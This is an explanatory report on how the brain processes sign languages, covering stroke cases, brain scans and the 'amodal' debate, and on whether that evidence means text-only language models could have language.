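# Sign-language neuroscience, the independence of language from any one sense, and text-only language models

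## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Sign languages are the natural languages of deaf communities. Signers produce them with the hands, face and upper body, and perceive them by sight. Since the 1980s neuroscientists have studied how the brain handles signing, first in deaf people with brain injuries and later with brain scanners. Their central finding is that signing relies on much the same left-hemisphere areas as speaking, and many conclude that knowing a language does not depend on hearing or having a voice.

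That conclusion seems to bear on language models, the computer systems that learn from very large amounts of text. If deaf people can fully command a language without hearing, then perhaps a model's inability to hear, see or speak is not enough reason to deny that it has language or understands anything, even if it has learned from text alone. This argument has two steps.

Step one:

1. Deaf people who sign and hearing people who speak use largely the same left-hemisphere areas for language.
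2. If such different channels lead to the same areas, then linguistic competence does not depend on any particular channel.
3. So linguistic competence is independent of channel.

Step two:

4. A text-only language model has no ears, eyes or voice.
5. If linguistic competence is independent of channel, the lack of ears, eyes and voice does not by itself rule it out.
6. So that lack does not by itself bar a text-only model from language, or from understanding.

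In this report, a channel is the sense and the body parts people use to take in and produce language. Speech uses hearing and the voice, signing uses sight and the hands, and some DeafBlind people use touch. Many papers call this "modality". Linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's words and grammar. It doesn't include knowledge of the world or how well someone uses the language on a given occasion.

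Hickok, Bellugi and Klima (1998) defend step one in *The neural organization of language*, which reviewed deaf signers with brain damage and concluded that "the neural organization of language is largely modality-independent". No published work appears to argue directly from signers' brains to text-only models, so step two is a reconstruction of how that argument would go. Its conclusion removes one objection to the idea that machines could have language, but leaves open whether any machine does. The phrase "or from understanding" also goes beyond what the brain studies set out to measure, since by "language" Hickok and colleagues meant mainly grammar and word structure, with some aspects of word meaning.

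### How a sign is built

In *Including Signed Languages in Natural Language Processing*, Yin, Moryossef and colleagues (2021) put the number of sign languages at around 200. These are not manual versions of the spoken languages around them. American Sign Language (ASL) and British Sign Language are mutually incomprehensible, although English is the majority language in both countries.

To make the ASL sign that linguists write as PLEASE, a signer holds a flat hand against the chest, palm inwards, and moves it in a circle. Changing only the movement turns PLEASE into HAPPY (Nielson and Mayberry, 2025, *Production of real signs but not pseudosigns affected by age of acquisition*). Signs can also differ only in handshape or location. *Phonological development in American Sign Language-signing children* gives the examples of THINK and KNOW, which differ only in handshape, and THINK and DISAPPOINT,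 which differ only in location, with THINK made at the forehead and DISAPPOINT at the chin. Like the sound "p", the circling movement does not mean "please" by itself. Linguists call this level of meaningless, recombinable parts phonology, even when no sound is involved.

Signers' mistakes suggest that the parts of a sign are real to them and not just a convenience for linguists. Signers make slips of the hand, getting one part wrong, much as speakers make slips of the tongue. Emmorey (2021), in *New Perspectives on the Neurobiology of Sign Languages*, reports that signers also have "tip-of-the-finger" states, in which they know the meaning but can't recall the sign's form.

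Until 1960 few linguists would have looked for such parts. Capirci, Bonsignori and Di Renzo (2022) recall in *Signed Languages* that the linguist Charles Hockett published a list that year of features he believed every language shares, with the vocal-auditory channel first. Also in 1960, William Stokoe, who worked at Gallaudet, a college for deaf students in Washington, published *Sign Language Structure*. Most people thought signs were close to mime and could not be broken into parts. Stokoe broke them into handshape, location and movement, and showed that these combine systematically. Linguists came to accept sign languages as languages largely because of that analysis.

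Capirci and colleagues think that researchers, to win recognition for signing, stressed its likeness to speech and neglected what signing does that speech does less or not at all. An ASL sign takes about twice as long to produce as an English word, yet the two languages convey information at similar rates, partly because a signer can do several things at once. A signer can mark a question with the face while naming the topic with the hands. A signer can also place a cat on one side and a dog on the other, then show who chased whom by the direction of the verb. In a classifier construction, the handshape stands for a kind of object, such as a vehicle, and the hand's path can show how the vehicle swerved.

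The complaint matters for step one because Hickok and colleagues treat signing as a natural experiment in which linguistic structure stays constant and only the channel changes. If Capirci and colleagues are right, the structure also changes somewhat, so a difference between signers' and speakers' brains could come from the language as well as from the hands and eyes. Similarities are easier to interpret, because an area that both groups use despite such differences is a good candidate for a general role in language.

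### The brain areas, and how researchers study them

Four brain areas recur in this research. In most people, the left-hemisphere version of each matters more for language. Lateralisation is the degree to which one side of the brain does more of a task than the other. The roles in the table follow Emmorey, and several are still debated.

| Area | Where it lies | What researchers link it to |
|---|---|---|
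| Inferior frontal gyrus | Lower part of the frontal lobe; includes Broca's area | Retrieving words or signs and combining them into sentences |
| Superior temporal cortex | Upper part of the temporal lobe, next to the hearing areas | Understanding words, signs and sentences |
| Supramarginal gyrus | Lower front part of the parietal lobe | Assembling the form of a word or sign; more active in signing than in speaking |
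| Superior parietal lobule | Top of the parietal lobe | Planning where the arm and hand go without watching them; active in signing and not in speech |

The frontal and temporal areas belong to the language network, a set of connected areas that respond to language but only weakly to other tasks.

In lesion studies, researchers test people with a brain injury, often from a stroke, and look for the area whose damage goes with a particular loss, such as aphasia, a loss of language ability. The method's main advantage over scanning, as *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* (Moore, Demeyere and colleagues, 2023) explains, is that it can identify areas a function needs, while scanning shows only areas that take part. But strokes follow the blood vessels, so neighbouring areas tend to be damaged together, and if two areas are never damaged separately, researchers can't tell their roles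 apart.

This problem has come up in research on signers. Hickok and other researchers linked poor comprehension of ASL to damage in the left temporal lobe. But according to *Cross-Linguistic Differences in the Neural Representation of Human Language*, a 2013 review, the damage in all of those cases also extended into the parietal lobe, so either area or both could be responsible. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* describes a further, logical limit. If damage to an area impairs a process, then damage there is enough to impair it, but damage elsewhere might do the same.

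Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve activity by a few seconds. It covers the whole brain and works in healthy volunteers, which makes it far easier to study signers in useful numbers. Its results are correlational, and they show differences between two conditions, so a poor choice of comparison can hide an active area. Emmorey describes a study of Japanese Sign Language that reported no activity in superior temporal cortex while deaf signers watched sentences. The study used the same sentences played backwards as the comparison. Many signs remain intelligible in reverse, unlike speech, so the area was probably active in both conditions and the subtraction cancelled it out.

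Lesion studies and brain scans can give different results without either being wrong. A lesion study usually tests one ability, such as naming pictures, while a scan picks up all the brain activity involved in watching a signer, including reading facial expressions and any mental imagery. An overlap in fMRI activity between two tasks also doesn't prove that the area does the same job in both, because each point in the image averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons.

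Electrical stimulation during surgery provides a little direct evidence. Emmorey describes a deaf patient who produced wrong handshapes, not just sloppy ones, when the left supramarginal gyrus was stimulated. Such cases are few, and the review *Awake craniotomy and language assessment in deaf patients* calls them anecdotal.

### Four claims that go by the name "amodal"

Researchers often report results like these by calling language, or some part of it, "amodal". The word covers at least four claims, and they differ a great deal in strength:

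- Language does not need speech.
- Language is channel-independent: the same competence can work through any of several channels.
- Language is amodal in the strict sense: the brain stores or computes it in a form that belongs to no sense.
- Language needs no contact with the world: a learner could acquire it without ever perceiving or acting on the things that words are about, or sharing them with anyone.

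One community of fluent signers is enough to show that language does not need speech, and brain scans are hardly needed to establish this. More evidence is needed to show that language is channel-independent, meaning that the same competence can work through different channels. Signing might have been a separate skill that serves the same purposes as language, and evidence that signed and spoken language share brain areas counts against that possibility. But a competence that can use any of several channels may still need at least one. Deaf children who grow up without full access to any language, spoken or signed, often have lasting difficulties with language, which is a reason not to infer that language needs no channel at all.

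Strict amodality is a claim about the format in which the mind stores meanings. Kaup, Ulrich and colleagues (2023), in *Modal and amodal cognition*, illustrate it with the words "melody" and "stain". People mostly hear melodies and see stains, but on the traditional view the mind stores both meanings in one common format that no longer contains any particular sound or sight. The experiences may well have been needed to form the meanings, so a person's concepts could all be amodal and still all have come from the senses. Strict amodality therefore does not imply independence from the world. It is also much harder to test than channel-independence. Kaup and colleagues think that most areas of cognition use both sensory and abstract formats, and the philosopher Raia argues that the usual criteria for telling them apart wrongly force a choice between the two.

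Published papers use "amodal" for more than one of these claims. *How sensory-motor systems impact the neural organization for language* attributes "amodal" integration of grammar and meaning to left frontal cortex because the area responds to both signed and spoken sentences. That evidence supports channel-independence. *What, if anything, can be considered an amodal sensory dimension?* (Spence and Di Stefano, 2024) explains that perception researchers often call a property amodal when more than one sense can pick it up, as both sight and touch can pick up shape. Used this way, the word presupposes senses. *What we mean when we say semantic*, a glossary that 52 scholars settled by vote, cautions that a newcomer might reasonably take "amodal" to mean "no modality" and would often be mistaken.

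The claim that language is independent of the world is the closest to what a text-only model would need, but no study of signers tests it directly. The deaf people in these studies see, handle objects and live among other people. They lack one sense but have a great deal of what philosophers and psychologists call grounding, a link between words and what they are about, usually through perception, action or shared use. The main dispute about step two is whether a weaker claim would be enough.

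### What a text-only model is

A text-only language model is one whose training material consists of writing, with no images, sound or physical action. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a number. The model is a network with millions or billions of adjustable values. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and from the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the network so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. For a text of *T* tokens, the quantity to reduce is

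L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position *t* and the sum runs over all positions. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5, that position adds about 0.69 to the sum. At a probability of 0.01 it adds about 4.6. Nothing in the procedure compares the text with anything outside it, so what the model learns about stains it learns from sentences that mention them.

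After this stage, known as pretraining, developers usually add further training on model answers and human ratings. The raters can see and hear, but the model receives only more text and a score.

Whether a text-only language model has a "modality" depends on the definition. *What we mean when we say semantic* counts print as a modality, alongside vision, though one of its authors would keep the word for the senses. If a modality has to involve a sense and a body, as it does for signers and speakers, the model has none, because it receives numbers that stand for tokens and doesn't see print as a reader does.

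Most leading models of 2026 also process images, typically using a network that converts a picture into vectors, which the model processes along with those for text. Premise 4, that the model has no eyes, is at best doubtful for these models. The argument therefore concerns models trained purely on text, and the text stage of training in models that are trained on images only later. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, is a well-known text-only model, and developers were still releasing capable ones in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Sign languages are almost absent from the training data of such models because, as Yin and colleagues note, no signing community has widely adopted a written form. Signing appears in the data mainly through descriptions in other languages and through glosses like PLEASE, which leave out most of what the face and the signing space convey.

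## The evidence that language does not depend on speech or hearing

Until the 1980s, most researchers assumed, for sensible reasons, that the left hemisphere was specialised for speech. Speech sounds change very quickly, and the left hemisphere seemed better than the right at tracking quick changes. It also seemed good at producing the long, precisely ordered sequences of movement that speaking requires. The layout of the brain also suggested that language might sit where it does because people hear and speak it. The temporal areas that matter for understanding speech lie around the hearing areas, and Broca's area lies just in front of the strip of cortex that moves the mouth.

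Signing can test whether hearing and speech determine where the brain processes language. It depends less than speech on very fast timing, uses the hands, and is perceived through the eyes. It also makes heavy use of space, which the right hemisphere handles more than the left in most people. If hearing and speech did determine the location, deaf signers should process language somewhere else, perhaps in the right hemisphere or at the back of the left one, near the visual areas. Hickok and colleagues accept that fast timing and the control of movement play some part in language, but they deny that these fully explain why the left hemisphere dominates it.

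### Strokes that take away signing

An early hint came from a hearing woman who was about to have brain surgery. Trettenbrein, Zaccarella and Friederici describe her case in *Functional and Structural Brain Asymmetries in Sign Language Processing*. She was a native speaker of English who had learned ASL at 18 and used it every day at work. Doctors injected a barbiturate into the artery that feeds her left hemisphere, briefly disabling its language areas, and she became temporarily aphasic in both languages. Her case allows a comparison of speech and sign in the same brain, but it provides little evidence about people who have never heard speech, because she could hear and had learned to sign late.

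The evidence from deaf people began with detailed studies of a few patients. *What the Hands Reveal About the Brain* (Poizner, Klima and Bellugi, 1990) describes three deaf signers, Gail D., Karen L. and Paul D., who had left-hemisphere damage.

Gail D. was a 38-year-old signer, deaf from birth, whose stroke had damaged most of the outer surface of her left frontal lobe, including Broca's area. She followed conversations well and could answer questions such as what colour grass is. But she now produced only single signs, mostly nouns, slowly and with visible effort. She no longer changed a verb's direction to show who did what to whom, or changed a sign's movement to mark other distinctions. When she described a standard test picture of a kitchen mishap, she named people and objects one at a time, spelled out a few English words with mistakes, and mimed the rest. A hearing patient with Broca's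 aphasia had described the same picture in much the same way, saying "Cookie jar . . . fall over . . . chair".

Karen L., who was 67, had damage mainly in the left parietal lobe. She was talkative, and her signing was fluent and mostly grammatical, but she often used the wrong handshape, movement or location. A speaker with aphasia might similarly say "tagle" for "table". She also misunderstood some instructions.

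Paul D.'s damage lay deep in the left hemisphere and extended towards the back. He signed fluently too, but he substituted signs of the same general kind, such as BED for CHAIR and DAUGHTER for SON. He also added inflections where they didn't belong. ASL has an inflection that turns QUIET into something like "taciturn". Paul D. applied it to BRILLIANT, which can't take it because it already describes a lasting quality, and produced a form that means roughly "always brillianting". His written English had similar errors, including invented words such as "gameship" and well-formed sentences that made little sense.

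In these cases, the damage impaired specific parts of language rather than signing as a whole. One patient lost most of the grammar, another mixed up the parts of signs, and the third chose the wrong signs and inflections. Speakers with aphasia show similar patterns. Paul D.'s errors also count against the idea that the left hemisphere handles language because it is good at sequences. His left-hemisphere damage disrupted ASL inflections, which usually change the movement of the sign itself, so the root and inflection appear together rather than one after the other as in "walk" plus "-ed".

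The match with hearing patients isn't perfect. Gail D. scored 100 per cent on one test of understanding verbs whose direction in space shows their subject and object, better than many of the young signers without brain damage. Poizner and colleagues suspect this was because her parietal lobe was largely intact, which would mean that some sign grammar relies on brain areas that matter less for speech.

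Single cases can mislead, because researchers tend to write up the striking ones. Hickok and colleagues therefore compared 13 signers who had left-hemisphere damage with 10 who had right-hemisphere damage. On a standard aphasia test that they had adapted to ASL, the left-damaged group did significantly worse at producing, understanding, naming and repeating signs. On a 32-item naming test, the right-damaged signers averaged 31.1 and none scored below 30, while the left-damaged signers averaged 25.2 and the lowest score was 12. Eight of the ten left-damaged signers whose damage included the classical language areas scored below everyone in the right-damaged group.

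Most of these people had not signed from birth, which could have distorted the result. The difference between left- and right-hemisphere damage held among those who were deaf from birth and had learned ASL early, but there were only three of them in each group. Bellugi, Klima and Hickok (2010), in *Brain Organization*, report that the age at testing, the age at which people became deaf and the age at which they first met ASL did not explain the difference either. The only signer they found with aphasia after right-hemisphere damage was left-handed and had language mainly in the right hemisphere, as a small share of hearing people do.

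Understanding signs appears to depend on the left temporal lobe, as understanding speech does. This is surprising because the temporal lobe's role in comprehension seems to follow from its role in hearing, so one would expect deaf people to understand signs with areas close to the visual cortex. Bellugi and colleagues describe a study in which 19 lifelong signers, 11 with left-hemisphere damage and 8 with right, were tested on single signs, simple one-step commands, and complicated commands with several steps. Signers whose damage included the left temporal lobe had significant difficulty with all three. Everyone else, including people with left-hemisphere damage elsewhere, scored above 95 per cent on the single signs and simple commands, and did worse only on the complicated ones.

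Bellugi and colleagues conclude that comprehension depends mainly on the left temporal lobe, whether the language is spoken or signed. This is probably a little too precise, since the damage in the key patients also reached into the parietal lobe. But the result makes it hard to argue that comprehension has moved to the right hemisphere in deaf signers, or that they understand signs mainly with visual areas.

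*A Case of 'Sign Blindness' Following Left Occipital Damage* (Hickok, Klima and colleagues, 1995) describes a deaf lifelong signer whose stroke damaged the visual areas at the back of the left hemisphere and the fibres that carry visual information across from the right hemisphere. She could still see half of the visual field, and she recognised objects normally. Her signing was fluent and grammatical, but she could not follow even a simple signed command.

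Hearing people with this kind of damage can often write but can't read what they have just written. The usual explanation is that their language areas are intact but no longer receive visual input. The same explanation works for the signer. She could still see signs with her right hemisphere, but on its own it could understand little more than an occasional single sign. Her vision was good enough for other purposes and her language areas could still produce ASL, but the two were disconnected. This makes her case better evidence than a low score on a comprehension test.

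Research on sign production has focused mainly on Broca's area. If this area matters for speech only because it is next to the cortex that moves the mouth, damage to it should not affect signing, since the cortex that moves the hands is higher up. Bellugi and colleagues describe a native signer with damage to Broca's area and the lower part of the motor cortex. At first she could not sign at all. Later she signed fluently, but she sometimes failed to find a sign and had unusual trouble coordinating her hands. When a sign needed only one hand, the other tended to copy it, and when the hands had to do different things, they drifted towards doing the same thing. The researchers did not find this problem in tasks unrelated to language.

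### Could it be a problem with movement?

Left-hemisphere strokes also cause apraxia, a difficulty with learned movements that is not due to weakness or poor coordination. Apraxia and aphasia often occur together, and some researchers have proposed that they share a cause. This theory seriously threatens the argument from signing, because signs are learned hand movements. If signers with left-hemisphere damage have only lost control over skilled gestures, then "sign aphasia" is a misleading name and their cases are not evidence about language. Poizner and colleagues devoted a chapter to this possibility.

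Part of their answer comes from the pattern of Gail D.'s errors. She could produce the ASL sign ACCEPT, which moves towards the signer's body. She could not produce the inflection that changes BLAME to "blame me", which also uses movement towards the body. In ACCEPT that movement is just part of the sign's form, while in "blame me" it has a grammatical function. A disorder of movement should affect both signs alike.

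Gail D. also had trouble on a test that required hardly any movement. Some pairs of ASL nouns and verbs, such as BROOM and SWEEP, differ only in how the hand moves. She could apparently see the difference, but she could not reliably tell which sign was the noun. She scored 60 per cent both on the first test and more than a year later, while the lowest score among the comparison signers was 80 per cent.

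The most persuasive evidence comes from signers who lost signs but kept gestures. In 1992, David Corina and colleagues described WL, an American signer who had marked difficulty producing and understanding ASL after left-hemisphere damage but could still communicate well with gestures. According to Trettenbrein and colleagues, WL would replace a sign with a mime, such as pretending to bounce a ball when unable to produce the sign BALL. In 2004, Jane Marshall and colleagues reported a similar case, a British signer they called Charles.

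Mimes and signs are both visible symbols made with the same arms and hands. If WL had lost the ability to control skilled hand movements, or to use symbols in general, WL should have lost mime as well, but could still mime. WL lost signs that look like what they stand for just as readily as other signs, even though some are so close to mime that an outsider can guess them. This suggests that even a sign that looks like a picture is stored as a word.

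A mild movement problem, rather than a language problem, could plausibly explain why WL could mime but had trouble signing. A mime can be rough and still be understood, whereas a sign with a slightly wrong handshape may be a different sign or no sign at all. A movement problem could therefore ruin signs before it ruined mimes. A patient who could sign but not mime would be stronger evidence against this explanation than another patient like WL.

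A disorder of movement may well have added to some of these patients' difficulties, especially Gail D.'s, but it can't be the whole explanation. WL had difficulty understanding signs as well as making them. Gail D. and Paul D. made errors in written English that resembled their errors in ASL, although writing uses quite different movements. Paul D.'s signing was also often more complicated than it should have been, which clumsiness would not explain.

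Signing does not seem to be left-lateralised just because most people sign mainly with the right hand, which the left hemisphere controls. Emmorey describes a brain-scanning study in which deaf signers showed nearly identical activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus whether they produced verbs with the right hand or the left. She also describes work by Eva Gutiérrez-Sigut and colleagues, who measured blood flow to the two hemispheres in hearing people fluent in both BSL and English. Producing signs was more left-lateralised than producing words. The researchers also tested people who knew no signs and found that hand movements alone could not account for this difference.

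The patients also do not seem to have had a general problem with space. Several signers with right-hemisphere damage produced badly distorted drawings but had no aphasia, although such damage can affect how people sign about spatial layouts. People with left-hemisphere damage tend to leave small details out of drawings, but Bellugi and colleagues found no link between this and signing ability. Some of the patients with the worst signing drew the details almost perfectly.

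### What brain scans add

The first scans of healthy signers, in the late 1990s, gave conflicting results. Some teams found strong activity on both sides of the brain when people watched ASL. Others, including Laura-Ann Petitto's group, which scanned signers of ASL and of Quebec Sign Language, mainly found activity in the left-hemisphere areas known from speech. Mairéad MacSweeney and colleagues compared BSL with spoken English that people could both see and hear, and found that the two languages were equally left-lateralised. *Moving from hand to mouth* cites this result, along with some differences in the areas involved outside the shared network.

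One way to deal with conflicting small studies is to pool them. Trettenbrein, Papitto and colleagues (2021), in *Functional neuroanatomy of language without speech*, combined 23 experiments in which 316 deaf signers watched signing. Their method finds where in the brain the points of peak activity reported by each study cluster more closely than chance would predict. The paper's appendix lists eight sign languages, including British, Japanese and Polish, which is valuable because ASL dominates the lesion studies.

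The peaks clustered in frontal, temporal and occipital areas of both hemispheres. In the left hemisphere, the largest cluster was in Broca's area. The researchers measured lateralisation on a scale from −1, entirely right, to +1, entirely left. The whole brain scored 0.24, a slight lean to the left. Broca's area and its counterpart on the right scored 0.68, and the rear part of Broca's area scored 0.78. The brain's response to a video of a person signing is therefore left-lateralised mainly in particular areas, and much of the rest is fairly evenly balanced between the hemispheres.

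Some of this activity must come from watching a person move, whether or not the movements mean anything. To separate that out, the team used a second set of 26 experiments, in which 431 hearing people watched pointing, miming, facial expressions and similar actions. Three clusters were specific to signing: one in Broca's area, one further back and higher in the left frontal lobe, and one in the right superior temporal gyrus. The team then looked up these locations in a database of several thousand scanning studies. The location in Broca's area appeared most often in studies of language in people who don't sign. In the Max Planck Society's *How the brain processes sign language* (2021), Trettenbrein concluded that "the brain is therefore specialized in language per se, not in speaking."

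The pooled data give good reason to think that signers and speakers both use Broca's area for language, but the "per se" is harder to justify. The same spot was also active in studies of attention and memory, though less often, so activity there is not a sure sign of language. In the comparison with watching actions, one group was deaf and had signed for years, while the other could hear and had never signed. Deafness and signing experience could therefore have contributed to the result, as well as the difference between signs and gestures.

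It is also odd that the pooled studies showed no consistent activity in the left posterior temporal lobe, which the lesion studies suggest is essential for understanding signs. Many of the individual studies did find activity there. Trettenbrein and colleagues suggest that the location varied between studies because only some of the videos included mouth movements. Mouth movements shift the activity forward within the temporal lobe, so the peaks may have been too scattered to form a cluster. This explanation seems plausible, but it was proposed after the results were known.

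A better way to compare signs with gestures is to show both to the same people. Newman, Supalla and colleagues (2015) did this with deaf signers and hearing people who didn't sign, in *Neural systems supporting linguistic structure, linguistic experience, and symbolic communication*. The hearing group mostly used areas involved in watching human actions. In signers, left frontal and temporal language areas responded to ASL. They also responded to the gestures, but less strongly (Medical Xpress, 2015). Newman and colleagues suggest that long experience of signing leads these areas to analyse any communicative hand movement, even when it has no grammar.

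This result supports the idea that the areas become involved because people know a language in that channel, since the same gestures did not activate them in people who don't sign. But it also complicates the case for channel-independence, because it means that a response in these areas does not prove that the brain has detected any grammar. The stronger response to ASL is therefore the important part of the result. It fits with the cases of WL and Charles, whose strokes affected signs far more than gestures.

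The difference between signing and miming is clearer in production. *Stronger neural response to canonical finger‐number configurations* summarises an earlier study by Emmorey and colleagues in which deaf signers either produced ASL verbs or mimed actions. The verbs produced more activity in the left inferior frontal cortex, and the mimes produced more in the superior parietal cortex on both sides. Emmorey also found no significant difference between verbs that look like mimes, such as HAMMER, and verbs that don't, such as MEASURE.

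### Phrases and sentences

So far the evidence comes mostly from comparing signing as a whole with something that isn't language, so the shared areas might only support recognising signs and recalling their meanings. If linguistic competence includes grammar, the areas that help speakers combine words should also help signers combine signs.

A common test compares sentences with lists of unconnected signs, which contain similar vocabulary but no grammar. When MacSweeney and colleagues did this in British Sign Language in 2006, sentences produced more activity in two parts of the language network, the left inferior frontal cortex and the back of the left temporal lobe.

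Inubushi and Sakai (2013), in *Functional and anatomical correlates of word-, sentence-, and discourse-level integration*, compared three levels of language processing in 28 deaf signers of Japanese Sign Language. The participants watched sentences from the same dialogue in every task, but looked for made-up signs in the first, grammatical mistakes in the second, and remarks that didn't fit the conversation in the third. Activity in the frontal language areas increased and spread from the first task to the second, and again from the second to the third.

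Task difficulty alone doesn't predict the order, because people did worst on the grammatical task and somewhat better on the later, conversational one. A bigger limitation is that the participants ranged in age from 12 to 54 and had started signing anywhere from birth to age 22. On average they caught only 57 per cent of the grammatical mistakes. The researchers allowed for age and for when people had learned to sign, but this is not a study of typical native signers.

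The most demanding test varies the size of the phrases while keeping the number of words the same. Some sequences contain unconnected words, some contain short phrases, and others form a full sentence. An area that builds grammatical structure should respond more strongly as the phrases get longer. In people reading French, the left inferior frontal gyrus and the left superior temporal sulcus show this pattern.

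Results from signers have been weaker in the two studies that Trettenbrein and colleagues describe. In French Sign Language, Antonio Moreno and colleagues found the main effect in structures deep inside the brain and a smaller one in the left-hemisphere language areas. In ASL, William Matchin and colleagues found increased activity in the left superior temporal sulcus only for the most complex sequences, and no such effect in Broca's area.

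That null result counts against the view that Broca's area handles grammar in every language, but it doesn't refute it, since small studies can miss real effects and the sequences are difficult to construct in a language that expresses several things at once. It does suggest that the temporal lobe is more likely than Broca's area to have a role in building signed sentences, at least when people are watching them and not producing them. This is not much of a problem for channel-independence in general, because the temporal area that did respond also responds in readers. But grammar is central to that claim, and Trettenbrein and colleagues find it unsatisfying that so few researchers have studied it in signers.

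The match is closer in production. Esti Blanco-Elorrieta and colleagues had deaf signers and hearing English speakers describe the same pictures in two-word phrases. They used magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields of active neurons and, unlike fMRI, is fast enough to follow the planning of a phrase. According to San Diego State University's *Spoken and Signed Language Use the Same Neural Pathways* (2018), both the timing and the location of this planning were comparable in ASL and English. The timing matters because two languages could use the same areas at different stages. The phrases were very simple, though, so the study can't show that longer sentences work the same way.

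Electrical recordings from the scalp also show that signers and speakers process meaning with similar timing. When a word doesn't fit the meaning of a sentence, the brain produces a negative wave about 400 milliseconds later, and signs that don't fit have the same effect. Responses to grammatical mistakes in signing are less consistent, since some teams have found the early waves that speakers show and others haven't. Trettenbrein and colleagues point out that all of these studies used mistakes in the direction in which verbs are signed, which involves space as well as grammar.

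Cued speech lets researchers compare people who take in the same language through different senses. Deaf people who use it lip-read a spoken language while the speaker makes handshapes near the face to distinguish sounds that look alike on the lips. *The Neural Basis of Speech Perception through Lipreading and Manual Cues* compared deaf adults who had grown up with cued French with hearing people who saw and heard French words. Both groups used the middle and superior temporal gyri and the left inferior frontal gyrus. The study used single words, so it did not test grammar, but it shows that these areas can process the words of a spoken language in people who take them in entirely by eye.

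### Recordings from the surface of the brain

Electrodes placed directly on the brain give a much sharper picture than a scan, though from very few people. Emmorey describes a 2020 study in which Matthew Leonard and colleagues recorded from one profoundly deaf person who had learned ASL early. The task was to decide whether each sign on a screen was real or made up, but the participant often copied the sign, spelled it out, or corrected a made-up sign into a real one, so the recordings captured signing as well as watching.

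Some electrodes over the left supramarginal gyrus and the nearby motor and sensory areas responded to particular handshapes or locations. The responses followed linguistic distinctions, separating open handshapes from closed ones at one level and fingerspelled words from ordinary signs at a higher level. This pattern did not appear when the hand was only moving from the end of one sign to the start of the next, so hand movement alone did not produce it.

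In speakers, similar recordings show activity organised by features such as lip rounding and tongue position. The patterns in speakers and signers are alike in organisation more than in location, since part of the cortex involved controls the mouth in speakers and the hands in signers. This is a different kind of evidence from an overlap on a scan. It suggests, tentatively because the signing data come from one participant, that the brain breaks signs down into parts that have no meaning of their own, much as it does words.

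Stimulating the supramarginal gyrus caused wrong handshapes in one patient. Emmorey also describes a deaf signer in whom stimulating the left inferior frontal gyrus caused wrong handshapes, wrong locations or no sign at all. Stimulating the fibres that connect the two areas caused similar errors. The stimulation also set off a burst of activity in the supramarginal gyrus 6 to 8 seconds later, which suggests that the two areas work together.

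Awake craniotomy in deaf patients is the closest thing to an experiment in which researchers switch off part of the language network. *Awake craniotomy and language assessment in deaf patients*, a 2026 review, collects such cases and notes that experienced interpreters could distinguish language errors from failures of movement. But the cases are anecdotal and can't settle the questions that brain scans and stroke cases leave open.

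### One capacity with several outlets

Angela Friederici and her colleagues at the Max Planck Institute in Leipzig draw this evidence into a theory. In their view, language is fundamentally a capacity for combining words into nested structures. In "the cat chased the dog", for example, "the" and "dog" form a unit that then combines with "chased". Speaking and signing are two ways of externalising these structures, or turning them into something another person can perceive. Human biology provides the capacity, but the form a child uses to express it depends on what the child can perceive and what the people nearby use.

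Some of the best evidence comes from children. Deaf children of signing parents reach the main stages of language at about the same ages as hearing children. Their vocabularies in BSL grow at nearly the same rate as those of hearing children in English. In ASL, the signs for "me" and "you" are simply points at the person, and deaf babies already point at people at nine months. Yet Petitto found in 1987 that deaf children later go through a period of mixing up these signs, at the same age at which hearing children confuse the words "me" and "you". The children seem to have stopped treating the point as a gesture and started treating it as a word.

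The arcuate fasciculus, a large bundle of fibres that links the frontal and temporal language areas, does not seem to need sound to develop normally. Trettenbrein and colleagues describe two studies that compared this bundle in deaf people who had signed from early in life and hearing people who didn't sign. Neither study found a difference between the groups, and one found that the bundle was more developed on the left in both. Another team found that language production in deaf children aged about eight was left-lateralised whether they were signing, speaking English or doing both.

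These findings best support the part of the theory about outlets. It is harder to show that the shared capacity consists of building nested structures. That idea comes mostly from linguists' analyses of sentences, and Trettenbrein and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted account of how the units of linguistic theory relate to brain areas or groups of neurons. A person could accept all the evidence from strokes and scans and still think the shared areas do something less specific, such as linking learned forms to meanings.

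In this theory, language still depends on experience. Friederici's group describe the development of the language system as "input-dependent but modality-independent", which fits the lasting difficulties of deaf children who grow up without full access to any language.

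## The evidence that signing and speaking are handled differently in the brain

If speech and sign are two ways of using one capacity, they should differ in the brain only in how language is perceived and produced. Several researchers, among them David Corina, Karen Emmorey, Helen Neville and Daphne Bavelier, think the differences go further. Most of their evidence concerns the right hemisphere and the parietal lobes.

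Corina, Laurel Lawyer and Deborah Cates suggest in *Cross-Linguistic Differences in the Neural Representation of Human Language* that the desire to win recognition for signing also influenced brain research. They suggest that researchers tended to see results that showed differences between signing and speech as errors in method.

### The dispute of 1998

The argument began with a brain-scanning study, *Cerebral organization for language in deaf and hearing subjects* (Neville, Bavelier and colleagues, 1998). It compared hearing people who knew only English, deaf people who had signed ASL from birth, and hearing people who had deaf parents and had grown up with both languages. The groups were small, with 7 to 12 people in each comparison. Everyone read English sentences, one word at a time, and watched film of a deaf signer producing ASL sentences. As a baseline, they also saw strings of consonants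 and made-up gestures that resembled signs.

When the hearing people read English, their left-hemisphere language areas responded strongly and the right hemisphere only weakly. Deaf signers watching ASL used the same left-hemisphere areas, but their right hemispheres were also very active. This right-hemisphere activity covered the whole length of the superior temporal lobe, the lower frontal lobe, and the angular gyrus, a parietal area just behind the supramarginal gyrus.

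Hearing native signers showed the same pattern, so deafness alone could not explain it. In a single session, their brains responded mainly in the left hemisphere to printed English and in both hemispheres to ASL. Neville and colleagues concluded that the structure of ASL, which conveys grammar partly through space, involves the right hemisphere in language processing.

Hickok, Bellugi and Klima (1998), in *What's right about the neural organization of sign language?*, objected that the study had compared filmed signing with print. A person signing on film shows facial emotion, makes gestures, and varies the rhythm and emphasis of the sentences. Print has none of this, and in hearing people the right hemisphere processes much of it. The proper comparison for a film of someone signing is a film of someone talking, with sound.

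They knew of one published study that had made this comparison. In 1994, Söderfeldt and colleagues measured blood flow in the brains of hearing native signers and found more activity at the back of the temporal lobes for signing than for speech that participants could only hear. The difference disappeared when participants could also see the speaker, but the method was much coarser than fMRI and could easily have missed a difference.

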